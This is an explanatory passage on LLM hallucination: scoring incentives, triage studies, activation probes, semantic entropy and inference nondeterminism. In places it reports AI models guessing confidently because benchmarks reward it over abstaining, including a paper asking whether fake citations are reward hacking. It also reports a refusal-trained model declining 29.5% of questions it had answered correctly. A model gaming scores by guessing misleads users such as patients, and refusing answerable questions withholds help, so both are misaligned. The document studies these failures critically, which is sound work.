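The last premise is that no checker can learn some facts. Spelling follows patterns, but nothing about a person's name indicates their birthday. For such arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues prove a bound based on the singleton rate, sr, which is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen once in a sample to estimate the chance that the next thing would be new. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. In full, with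 a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where m is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has (364 for birthdays) and N is the number of training examples. The corrections can be large. With perfect calibration and a singleton rate of 20%, the guaranteed error rate is 18% for a hundred million examples but under 8% for one million.

Post-training could in principle teach the model to abstain. But most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability q of being right scores q points on average, so guessing beats abstaining whenever the guess has any chance of being right. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined grade this way. Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so, the argument goes, they choose models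 that guess.

This step is less certain than the theorem. The arithmetic shows the best strategy for someone taking the test, but how strongly test scores shape the models that developers release is an empirical question. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, concedes that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations but argues that they set the wrong incentives.

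The proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 0.75, the deduction is 3 points. An answer with a 60% chance of being right then scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average, and one with an 80% chance scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2. Answering therefore raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above the threshold.

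A later version of the paper in Nature, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), tested how scoring affects the case for a simple safeguard. Each of four models answered 4,326 factual questions twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they didn't, it abstained. The published scores imply these shares of right and wrong answers:

| Model | Right, without → with safeguard | Wrong, without → with safeguard |
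|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The safeguard removed between a third and two-thirds of the wrong answers, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it for all four models. With a one-point penalty for wrong answers stated in the question, the safeguard raised every model's score. With stated penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" every time. Newer models have replaced these four, so the figures are not current error rates.

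### Objections and later work

The lower bound applies to calibrated pretrained models, so it doesn't make hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise outputs "I don't know". This program never hallucinates, but it isn't calibrated in their sense, so the bound doesn't apply to it.

The theorem is also of little use for decisions with few options. A yes/no question has one right answer and one wrong one, so |V|/|E| is 1. Since err_check can hardly exceed one half, the bound guarantees nothing. A separate result for multiple choice guarantees only that a model's error rate on yes/no questions is at least that of the best checker of this kind. The theory is more informative about free text, such as the name of a drug or a reference to a study, where many wrong answers are possible.

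The singleton rate does not explain made-up references, however, which are among the best-known hallucinations. Most publications appear many times in training text, on authors' web pages and in other papers' reference lists. Kalai and colleagues reply that this doesn't contradict the singleton rate as a lower bound on hallucination, and they suggest, plausibly, that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. They also cite follow-up experiments by Miao and Kearns that largely support the predicted link between singletons, calibration and hallucination.

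*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) objects that the 2025 analysis names both missing knowledge and the reward for guessing as causes but doesn't separate them by experiment. It proposes a test that compares questions about obscure but real publications with unanswerable ones. The model can retrieve about equally little in both cases, but the honest answer differs. The distinction matters in practice because a hospital could fix missing knowledge by giving the model access to a medical database, but a habit of guessing would persist whenever the search found nothing.

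Defining a fact is also difficult. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala defines a fact as whatever the source documents could contain. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a true statement that is missing from Wikipedia. The 2025 paper avoids this problem by allowing any division into valid statements and errors, but it still assumes training text without errors. Real text has many, which should make error rates higher than the bound.

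Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that stated penalties are limited because users rarely specify a confidence threshold. A patient with chest pain will not write that a wrong answer loses nine points. The hospital could put such a rule in its own instructions, and *I-CALM* (2026) similarly uses incentives to encourage abstention without retraining the model. Other researchers train models to abstain, or try to detect wrong answers from the models' activations.

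### Recent results in examinations

*Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) tested 38 models, from the old Gemini 2.0 Flash to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3.7 Max, on sixty graduate-level microeconomics problems. Each problem had a single verifiable answer, and none of the problems was available online. Each model answered every version of every problem five times. Another model, Grok 4.3, did most of the grading, and a second grader agreed with it on 97.6% of the answers that both marked.

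On the unaltered problems, the models were right 58.7% of the time. The best reached 83.4% and the weakest 27.4%. These figures probably understate what some of the models can do, because Akimitsu used default settings, which left the separate reasoning mode off for 16 of the 38 models. Models that reason by default averaged 66.5%. Stronger models have come out since the study.

Akimitsu then added a passage, typically 37 words long, that looked relevant but did not change the correct answer. Accuracy fell by 12.3 percentage points on average, and 37 of the 38 models did worse. The written answers showed little sign of this drop. When asked for an explanation, the models gave one about as often as before, and their final answers followed from the stated reasoning almost as often.

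The models' difficulty ratings were a poor guide to their errors. In separate calls, Akimitsu asked each model to rate the problems from 1 to 10 without solving them. Accuracy was about 67% on each of the two quarters rated easiest and 38% on the quarter rated hardest. A reviewer who checked only the problems rated hard would therefore miss many errors. The title's claim that models become more confident has weaker support. On average, the models rated the altered problems 0.18 points easier, which was not statistically significant at the usual threshold, and a difficulty rating is only an indirect measure of confidence.

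### Recent results in medicine

The most direct evidence on triage is a test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, launched on 7 January 2026. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York wrote 60 descriptions of patients and presented each under 16 conditions, which gave 960 responses. They published the results in Nature Medicine in February. NDTV's *ChatGPT Health Under-Assesses Emergencies, Big Study Warns Of Safety Risks* reports that the service rated 52% of emergencies as less urgent than they were and advised, for example, an appointment within 24 to 48 hours. It recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions but missed cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy* gives failure rates of 48% for emergencies and 35% for non-urgent cases.

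In borderline cases, the advice also shifted when friends or relatives played down the symptoms. The odds of a less urgent recommendation were 11.7 times as high (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6). An increase of that size would raise a 10% chance of a less urgent recommendation to about 57%.

Like the 30 images of one item, the 960 responses are less evidence than they seem, because they come from only 60 descriptions. Only some of those describe emergencies, and a service that misses one case of ketoacidosis may miss it under all 16 conditions. The researchers submitted the paper eight days after the launch, so the results describe the service's first days. OpenAI replied that the test did not reflect typical use and that it continually updates the model. The current failure rate may well be different.

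A model's average accuracy also may not reflect what its answers leave out. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, an October 2026 review, describes a comparison of six chatbots on chronic cough. Their average accuracy was about 80%, but important clinical information was missing in every case.

A model's accuracy alone also differs from the accuracy of the people who use it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised study in which the models did far better alone than members of the public did with their help. The models dated from 2024, so the size of the gap may have changed. But a better model doesn't automatically close it, because a user can still leave out an important symptom or ignore a correct suggestion.

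People with medical training may get more out of a model. In the randomised trial *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students diagnosed written cases. Those with access to a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. For one rare disease of the blood vessels, the figures were 85.3% and 0%.

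*Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment led to more appropriate patient care-seeking decisions* (Cheng, 2026) summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues in which a symptom-assessment tool reduced patients' uncertainty and led them to seek more appropriate care. To learn how often its patients will get wrong advice, a hospital would therefore have to test the model with the people who will use it.

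## Detecting wrong answers from the model's internal activity

A hospital cannot prevent every wrong answer, but it can try to flag doubtful ones for a nurse to check. It can use an error probe, which is a probe trained to recognise wrong answers, or semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers to the same question differ in meaning. Both can catch errors that a model makes when it has no firm answer, but they are much worse at catching falsehoods that the model has learned as fact.

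### Building an error probe

For the triage model, the hospital would take five steps:

1. Run the model on several thousand old messages and save its answers.
2. Label each answer right or wrong.
3. Store the activations at one layer and one token, often the last token of the answer at a layer in the second half of the model.
4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the labels from the activations.
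5. Test it on answers that played no part in the fitting.

If the layer has 4,096 activations per token, each answer becomes a list of numbers, h₁ to h₄₀₉₆. The logistic regression gives each activation a weight, adds up the weighted activations and turns the sum into a probability:

P(wrong) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆h₄₀₉₆ + b

A sum of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a sum of 2 gives 0.88. Fitting the probe means searching for the weights w and constant b that make the training answers' labels most probable. With over 4,000 weights, a probe can memorise a few thousand answers, so researchers usually add a penalty for large weights.

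The usual score for a probe is the AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random wrong answer above a random right one. Suppose a probe scores three wrong answers 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two right answers 0.5 and 0.2. Pairing each wrong answer with each right one gives six pairs. The probe ranks the wrong answer higher in five of them, so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect probe gets 1.

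How well a detector appears to work depends heavily on how answers are labelled right or wrong. Doctors' labels are expensive, so Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, had a second language model judge about 15,000 answers. A probe trained on such labels also learns the judge's mistakes. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares two ways of labelling the same answers. One detector, based on how improbable a model's own words were, scored 0.85 when answers were labelled wrong for sharing few words with a reference answer. It scored only 0.58 when a language model judged the meaning, a method that agrees better with human judgement.

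Once trained, a probe takes almost no time to run. Salehmohamed and colleagues' probes needed under 7 milliseconds per answer, while generating an answer took about 4.3 seconds.

### Near-perfect scores on ready-made answers

In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, Aiersilan (2026) tested probes on three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Aiersilan quantized the models, storing each parameter in 4 bits, so that they would fit on a cheap graphics card. Each question set supplied 400 answers, about half of them right, and Aiersilan used a fifth of the 400 for testing.

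On HaluEval-QA, where each question comes with a background passage, the best probes reached an AUROC of 0.998 for all three models. On TruthfulQA, a set built around common human misconceptions, their scores ranged from 0.904 to 0.925. These figures come from the best layer for each model and only about 80 test answers, so they are probably a little too high. Aiersilan estimates that using one fixed layer per model would lower the AUROC by at most 0.02.

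A bigger limitation is that the models only read answers supplied by the benchmark and didn't write any themselves. The probes therefore show that activations differ between true and false text, which may not help detect mistakes in answers a model writes itself. The probes may also have picked up on how the benchmark's wrong answers are worded. On HaluEval-QA, a simple measure of how widely attention is spread in the first layer reached 0.87 to 0.94, which suggests that separating these answers takes little knowledge.

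Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) tested this concern in *PARALLAX*. A method that compared only the wording of the answers, with no access to the model, scored 0.98 on HaluEval. One of their probes scored 0.96 on the same benchmark, but 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers. The drop may be smaller for Aiersilan's probes, because Hussain and Kantarcioglu put the right and the wrong answer into the same prompt and Aiersilan does not. Still, a score near 1 on HaluEval is weak evidence that a probe detects errors.

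In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) studied what such probes detect, also using ready-made answers, with three models and three datasets. They took the difference between the average activations for wrong and right answers as a direction. An answer's position along this direction predicted whether it was wrong with an AUROC of 0.834. A logistic regression on all the activations reached 0.952, and none of twelve more complicated designs beat it. One direction out of roughly 4,000 thus provides about three-quarters of the regression's advantage over guessing.

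Lee and colleagues put more weight on the finding that removing this direction lowers the AUROC to 0.499. But a logistic regression would give that result on almost any data. Removing the direction gives both groups the same average activations, so the regression's best weights are all zero. Their steering experiment is better evidence that the direction matters. Pushing one model's activations further along the direction made the model less truthful on TruthfulQA, and removing the direction made it more truthful.

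Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this simple account holds only for paired, ready-made answers. In a pilot, they applied the direction to 817 answers that a model had written itself, and the AUROC fell from 0.943 to 0.477. The direction also differs between datasets, with an average cosine of only about 0.12 (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones).

### Answers the model writes itself

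A hospital needs a probe for answers that its own model writes, and here the scores are lower. Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, trained ordinary probes on answers from three sizes of the Qwen3 model:

| Questions | 0.6 billion parameters | 8 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.766 | 0.762 | 0.755 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.821 | 0.776 | 0.704 |
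| Medical examinations (MedQA) | 0.514 | 0.700 | 0.737 |

Adding a few trainable vectors to the model's input raised the largest model's score on medical questions to 0.838, but training then required much more computation. One run on the mathematics questions took about 27 hours on a high-end graphics processor.

Neither kind of probe worked well on a new subject. When Mrykhin and Malykh trained the probes on two of the question sets and tested them on the third, the ordinary probe scored between 0.51 and 0.57, and the improved one between 0.52 and 0.63. The sets differ in answer format as well as subject, which makes this a hard test.

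*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports a more hopeful result for the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.3. Probes trained on any one of five kinds of true and false statements worked well on the other four. Probes trained on sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear, did not work on these statements. A single probe trained on all these domains did well on each. A hospital should therefore train its probe on errors from every department, though it cannot collect examples of a kind of error it hasn't noticed.

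The amount of training data also matters. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) reports scores of 0.879 to 0.894 on RAGTruth, a collection of answers based on supplied passages. Hussain and Kantarcioglu call the same benchmark unsolved for detection from activations, because their supervised probes scored below 0.5 on it. A likely reason for the difference is that Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski trained on 15,090 labelled answers, whereas Hussain and Kantarcioglu used 500 for training and testing together.

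A company that uses a closed model over the internet cannot read its activations, so Rathmayr and colleagues also had a second, open model read the passages, the question and the finished answer, and attached the probe to that model instead. One probe worked for answers from six different models and took 60 to 198 milliseconds per answer. When they asked the second model directly whether the answer contained unsupported claims, its replies were far less accurate than the probe, with AUROCs between 0.418 and 0.728.

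This probe checks whether the passages support an answer, not whether the answer is true. If a hospital's guideline gives an outdated dose, an answer that repeats it will pass. The probe's performance also depends on how the model is run. When the researchers accidentally ran the second model at a different numerical precision from the one used in training, the AUROC dropped by between 0.02 and 0.16.

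### Does the probe measure only length?

Wrong answers are often longer than right ones, so a detector might work mainly by measuring length. *HalluCXR* (2026), a test of models that describe chest X-rays, found that length alone predicted false statements with an AUROC of 0.843. Adding the model's confidence, the type of question and one other feature raised this only to 0.858. A hospital could use length as a warning sign, but this might stop working if someone told the model to be brief.

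Some probes detect more than answer length. In Lee and colleagues' data, length alone scored between 0.51 and 0.61, and correcting for it changed their probe's score by at most 0.003. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) sorted answers into four groups by length, and its detector scored at least 0.955 in each. The detector scored 0.865 on the longest tenth of answers, but that group had only 31 answers. Writing style is harder to rule out because it can't be reduced to a single number.

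### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, look for answers that are wrong and also arbitrary, in the sense that another random draw could have given a different one. Their method needs no labelled errors. It draws ten answers to the same question and puts two answers into the same group if each implies the other. "Paris" and "It's Paris" therefore count as one answer. In its simplest version, the semantic entropy is

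SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

where p(c) is the share of the answers in group c. One of their examples asks for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. The model sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D. If six answers named the first and four the second, the semantic entropy would be −0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 = 0.67. Ten answers with the same meaning give 0, and ten with different meanings give 2.30.

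Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed on the exact wording and 0.687 for a trained probe. The models, such as Llama 2, are now old. *The Illusion of Progress* tested slightly newer ones and found that semantic entropy did only a little better than the average length of the answers, at 0.77 against 0.72 for one model and 0.73 against 0.71 for the other.

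Aiersilan's results, in which no sampling method scored above 0.541, appear to contradict this, but the methods sampled the model's own answers while the labels belonged to answers from the benchmark. How much the model's answers vary is weak evidence of whether someone else's answer is true. Aiersilan draws the same conclusion and expects sampling to do better when the model writes the answers being labelled.

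Semantic entropy works on closed models but needs more computation than a probe. At 4.3 seconds per answer, ten extra answers take 43 seconds of computing, plus the time to compare their meanings. Running them in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation. The method can also group answers incorrectly. In one example, it treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers and flagged a correct reply.

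Semantic entropy, like a majority vote, doesn't help when a model keeps repeating the same error, as Farquhar and colleagues state. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* nevertheless calls it "readily usable as a safety gate in clinical workflows". It would not catch a triage service that consistently underrates one kind of emergency.

The word "confabulation" can hide this problem because it is used in two senses. Farquhar and colleagues use it for arbitrary errors, but *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses it for errors that recur however the question is phrased. A buyer who reads that a product detects confabulations should ask which kind of error it detects.

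### Unfamiliar names and learned falsehoods

A model's activations can reveal whether it recognises a name. Ferrando and colleagues, in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2025), used sparse autoencoders to find directions in these activations that distinguish people and films the model can recall facts about from those it can't. Steering along these directions made the model refuse questions about familiar names, or invent facts about unfamiliar names it would otherwise have declined to discuss. If the recognition signal fires for a name the model has no facts about, the model may confidently invent them.

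However, a model that recognises a name can still give a false answer. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, give the example of Barack Obama, who was born in Honolulu but whose name often appears near "Chicago" in training text. That association helps a model name a city where Obama lived, but it can also lead the model to give Chicago as his birthplace.

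To separate this kind of error from plain guessing, they gave two models 12,293 sentences to complete, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". They then blocked the attention that carries information from the name to the end of the sentence and measured how much the output probabilities changed. They counted a wrong answer as an error from a learned association if it depended on the name more than correct answers did on average, and as unassociated otherwise. Llama 3 8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 errors from associations and 7,381 unassociated errors.

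In correct recall, early layers build up information about the person, middle layers carry it to the end of the sentence, and late layers select the answer. Errors based on associations followed the same route. Changing the activations at the name or the last token disrupted these errors about as much as it disrupted correct answers, but it had far less effect on unassociated errors. This test matters because the researchers had used attention to define the groups, so a difference in attention alone would prove little.

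The detectors' AUROCs for Llama 3 8B differ sharply between the two kinds of error:

| Signal | Unassociated errors | Errors from learned associations |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe on the name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe on attention from the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the name | 0.87 | 0.48 |

So the last-token probe detects most guesses but does little better than chance on false associations. The second model, from Mistral, showed the same pattern, with scores of 0.92 for guesses and 0.63 for false associations. Cheang and colleagues conclude that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, rather than whether what it recalls is true. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because a score of 0.69 could still reflect a weak signal of truth.

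False associations are more common for well-known subjects, making up 14% of answers about the most popular names and 1% of those about the least popular. A medical equivalent might be a wrong treatment that is widely repeated for a common disease, although Cheang and colleagues tested only short factual completions.

Training a model to refuse doubtful questions has the same problem. After training on unassociated errors, Llama refused 82% of new questions with that kind of error, but only 28% of questions where it had a false association. It also refused 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. Training directly on false associations raised the refusal rate for false-association questions only to 33%.

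None of these experiments planted a falsehood in the training data to see whether a probe could find it later. A falsehood repeated in many training documents should be at least as hard to detect as an accidental association, because the model learns it in the same way as a fact. The good scores on TruthfulQA don't show whether probes can detect such falsehoods, because those probes were trained on labelled misconceptions and the models were processing other people's answers rather than generating their own. A hospital needs an outside source, such as a current guideline or a doctor, to catch a learned falsehood.

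### Neurons linked to invented citations

Invented references are a useful test because anyone can look up each part of a reference. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) had nine models generate about 108,000 references on 50 topics in computer science. They checked titles, authors, years, venues and DOIs (the permanent identifiers of publications) against a database and the web. When asked for 15 references at once, every model got the authors right less than 14% of the time.

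They then trained a separate probe for each part of the reference on the activations of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. On new topics, these probes had AUROCs between 0.81 and 0.92. When a probe trained on one part was used on the others, its AUROC was close to chance, at 0.46 to 0.59. A probe trained to detect false titles therefore can't reliably detect false authors, even in the same reference.

Next, the researchers looked for individual neurons, which are units in the layers that transform the numbers at each position. They fitted a regression that sets most weights to zero, repeated it on 20 random halves of the data, and kept the neurons that it selected in more than 60% of the runs and were more active in false references. This left between 30 neurons (for DOIs) and 224 (for titles) out of 1.77 million candidates. To test whether these neurons cause errors, the researchers multiplied the neurons'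 activity by four or switched them off. As a control, they switched off an equal number of random neurons.

| Part | Share correct, unchanged model | Its neurons × 4 | Its neurons off | Random neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3% | 4.7% | 82.8% | 59.9% |
| Authors | 17.5% | 8.5% | 23.7% | 15.3% |
| Year | 48.5% | 27.7% | 46.5% | 40.8% |
| Venue | 41.2% | 31.6% | 35.1% | 35.2% |
| DOI | 54.6% | 38.1% | 55.2% | 49.1% |

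The large increases in errors are hard to interpret because the experiment had no control in which random neurons were made four times as active. Amplifying the title neurons also reduced correct authors to zero and correct DOIs to 2.4%, so it may have damaged the model generally. Switching the neurons off clearly helped only with titles and authors, by about six percentage points each, or roughly six of the 100 or so references in each condition. Across the five parts, the benefit was not statistically significant compared with switching off random neurons (p = 0.062). The neurons are good candidates for a cause of invented citations, but the experiment does not establish that they are one.

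### How many flags are real errors

Even a good probe raises many false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose the triage model gives 1,000 answers, 5% of them wrong, and the probe has 90% sensitivity (it flags 90% of wrong answers) and 90% specificity (it leaves 90% of right answers unflagged). It flags 45 of the 50 wrong answers and 95 of the 950 right ones, so only 45 of the 140 flags, or 32%, mark real errors.

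Most test sets contain about as many wrong answers as right ones, which makes the same probe look much better:

| Wrong answers per 1,000 | Errors flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 50 | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 10 | 9 | 99 | 8% |

AUROC doesn't show this problem because it doesn't depend on how common errors are. Rathmayr and colleagues measured the effect with F1, a score that combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that are real errors. Their best probe had an F1 of 0.763 on test data in which 35% of answers contained unsupported claims. Its F1 fell to about 0.40 for the two models that made such claims in about 10% of answers.

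A probe with 90% sensitivity and specificity is also better than most in this section. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, its AUROC would be about 0.965. The ordinary probe for the largest Qwen3 model had an AUROC of 0.737 on medical questions, which under the same assumption means a sensitivity and specificity of about 67%. If 5% of answers were wrong, that probe would flag about 344 of every 1,000 answers, and 34 of those flagged would be wrong.

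The better probe could still save work, because a nurse who checks its 140 flagged answers instead of all 1,000 would find 45 of the 50 errors. The hospital could also raise the threshold to get fewer false alarms, but it would then miss more errors. If the remaining five errors are learned falsehoods, lowering the threshold may not catch them without also flagging a large share of the correct answers.

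## Unpredictable behaviour: why the same request gets different answers

Two patients may both write "chest pain since this morning", one on Monday and one on Tuesday, and the triage model may answer "urgent" to the first and "soon" to the second. There are four possible reasons:

- The software draws tokens at random, and the draws came out differently.
- The server rounded its arithmetic differently on the two days, which can happen even at temperature zero.
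- Something else in the input changed that shouldn't matter, such as the format of the date that the hospital's software adds to each message.
- The company that supplies the model replaced it with a new version overnight without telling the hospital.

These causes have different remedies. The hospital can switch off the random draw and, if it controls the server, make the rounding consistent. Neither step makes the model less sensitive to wording or stops the supplier from changing the model.

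### Repeatability and reproducibility

To measure how much a model's answers vary, a tester has to decide what to hold constant. The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance for makers of AI-enabled medical devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), defines *repeatability* as the agreement between repeated measurements under the same conditions. It defines *reproducibility* as the agreement between measurements under different conditions that the tester has specified in advance.

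Sending the triage model the same message ten times, with the same version and settings, tests repeatability. Sending it ten rewordings of the message, or running the model on two kinds of server, tests reproducibility. An unannounced update can invalidate either test because it changes the conditions without the tester knowing.

The FDA suggests summarising the results with the standard deviation and the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation as a percentage of the average. Suppose the model gives one patient urgency scores of 0.50, 0.55, 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70 in five runs. The average is 0.60, the standard deviation is about 0.08 and the coefficient of variation is 13%. If the hospital calls back everyone above 0.58 on the same day, this patient gets a call in three of the five runs. The test is easy to run because nobody has to establish how urgent the patient's case really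 was, but this also means a model can pass by giving the same wrong answer every time.

### Random draws

Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, measured how much a model's answers can change because of random draws alone. They asked open models four-option general-knowledge questions, repeating each question ten times at each of three temperatures. They counted an answer as consistent if the model picked the same option at least nine times.

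| Model | Consistent at 0.3 | At 0.7 | At 1.0 | Average accuracy, 0.3 → 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base version | 53% | 25% | 11% | 59.0% → 42.8% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 79% | 62% | 50% | 64.5% → 61.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct | 96% | 91% | 87% | 82.6% → 82.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 96% | 94% | 80.5% → 80.5% |

A stable average score can hide inconsistent answers, as the small Instruct model shows. At a temperature of 1.0, its overall score varied little between the ten repetitions (standard deviation 0.3 percentage points), but the model answered only half of the questions consistently. Over thousands of questions, chance gains and losses in the score cancel out. A developer who gets the same benchmark score twice therefore hasn't shown that the model gives the same answers each time.

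Consistent answers were more often right. At the same temperature, the same model was right on 86% of the questions it answered consistently, but on the rest its most frequent answer was right only about 42% of the time. Consistent answers can still be wrong. Another model, Mixtral 8x7B, answered 99% of questions consistently at the lowest temperature and was consistently wrong on 29% of all questions.

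The larger models in this study were much steadier than the small ones. Training a model to follow instructions also seems to help, since the Instruct version of Llama 3 8B was steadier than the base version. *Reliability Under Randomness* (Grover, 2025) reports a similar pattern in arithmetic. As the temperature rose from 0 to 1.0, a base model's accuracy fell from 5.8% to 3.8%, while the accuracy of two instruction-tuned models stayed level. This is weak support, because the only base model was also the weakest of the three, and a model's accuracy can stay level even when its individual answers change.

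### Why answers differ at temperature zero

Temperature zero removes the random draw, but online services still return different answers to the same text. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines, September 2025) argues that the main cause is the changing number of requests the server is handling, which changes the order in which numbers are added. A more common explanation is that a graphics processor does many calculations at once and adds up the results in whatever order they finish. But when He's test program repeated the same large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor, the result was identical every time.

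The effect builds up in four steps:

1. **Rounding makes the order of addition matter.** A computer stores only a limited number of digits. With three digits, 1000 + 4 = 1004 rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1000 + 8 = 1008 rounds to 1010. In one demonstration, adding the same eight numbers in different orders gave 102 different totals, all extremely close to the correct one.
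2. **Server load changes the batch size.** To use the processor efficiently, the server groups requests that arrive together into a batch. A message may share its batch with many others at nine in the morning and have the processor to itself at three at night.
3. **Batch size changes the order of addition.** In a large batch, each of the processor's cores can work out whole sums by itself. In a small batch some cores would be idle, so the software splits a sum among several cores and then combines their subtotals.
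4. **One changed token redirects the rest.** The final scores now differ by a tiny amount. If two tokens are almost tied, this can reverse their order, and every later token depends on the one that the software picks.

Nothing in this chain is random. If the server received exactly the same set of requests again, it would return the same answers. A patient's answer can change with the number of other messages the server is handling, but not with what those messages say. The patient can't know that number, so to them the variation is unpredictable.

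Thinking Machines gave Qwen3, a model with 235 billion parameters, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

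Both continuations are true, so this first divergence did no harm. The experiment counted texts as different even if they stated the same facts, and a one-word triage answer has far fewer places to diverge than an essay. The experiment still shows that temperature zero does not guarantee a repeatable answer.

The remedy is software that adds the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, a property called batch invariance. Attention involves sums over the earlier tokens. Ordinary software splits each sum into enough pieces to keep the cores busy, so it might split a text of 1,000 tokens into four pieces of 250 at one time and into a different number at another. The batch-invariant version always uses pieces of 256, which gives three full pieces and one of 232. With this software, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical.

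The fix slows the model down. On a smaller model, 1,000 requests for about 100 tokens each took 26 seconds with ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after an improvement to the attention step. The improved version took about 60% longer than the ordinary software, or 0.016 seconds more per request. That is trivial for a hospital with a few hundred messages a day, but not for a company that serves millions of users. A hospital that buys access to a closed model can't install the fix itself. Even with the fix installed, a change of hardware or software version may alter the results.

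### Which answers rounding can change

Rounding matters most when no token is clearly the most probable. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran exam questions 50 times per configuration on four open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters and recorded the probabilities of the candidate tokens. The scores used to calculate these probabilities varied by about the same amount for all tokens, but the probabilities varied most when they were between about 0.2 and 0.8, and hardly at all near 0 or 1.

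The softmax function explains the difference. With only two candidates, the probability of the first depends on the gap d between their scores:

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

If rounding changes the gap by a small amount ε, the probability changes by about p(1 − p)ε. For a change of 0.1, a probability of 0.5 becomes 0.525, while a probability of 0.99 becomes only 0.991. The factor p(1 − p) stays between 0.16 and 0.25 for probabilities from 0.2 to 0.8, falls to 0.09 at 0.1 and 0.9, and keeps shrinking towards 0 and 1. Because the effect has no sharp boundary, Fu and colleagues can also describe the affected range as 0.1 to 0.9.

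Most tokens are unlikely to change between runs, because the model is nearly certain about them. Across 50 runs, about 90% of the recorded probabilities barely changed, and only about 1% changed by five percentage points or more. In triage, however, the token the model is unsure about may be the decision itself. If "urgent" and "soon" are almost equally likely for a patient, a busy server could change the answer.

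The variation grew with batch size but was similar across the four models, four types of processor from Nvidia and Huawei, and versions of one model with 270 million to 12 billion parameters. Fu and colleagues therefore suggest that an operator could estimate the risk from a single run by checking how many tokens had intermediate probabilities. This would take much less computation than repeating every request, but they tested only English exam questions, one number format and models small enough to run on a single processor.

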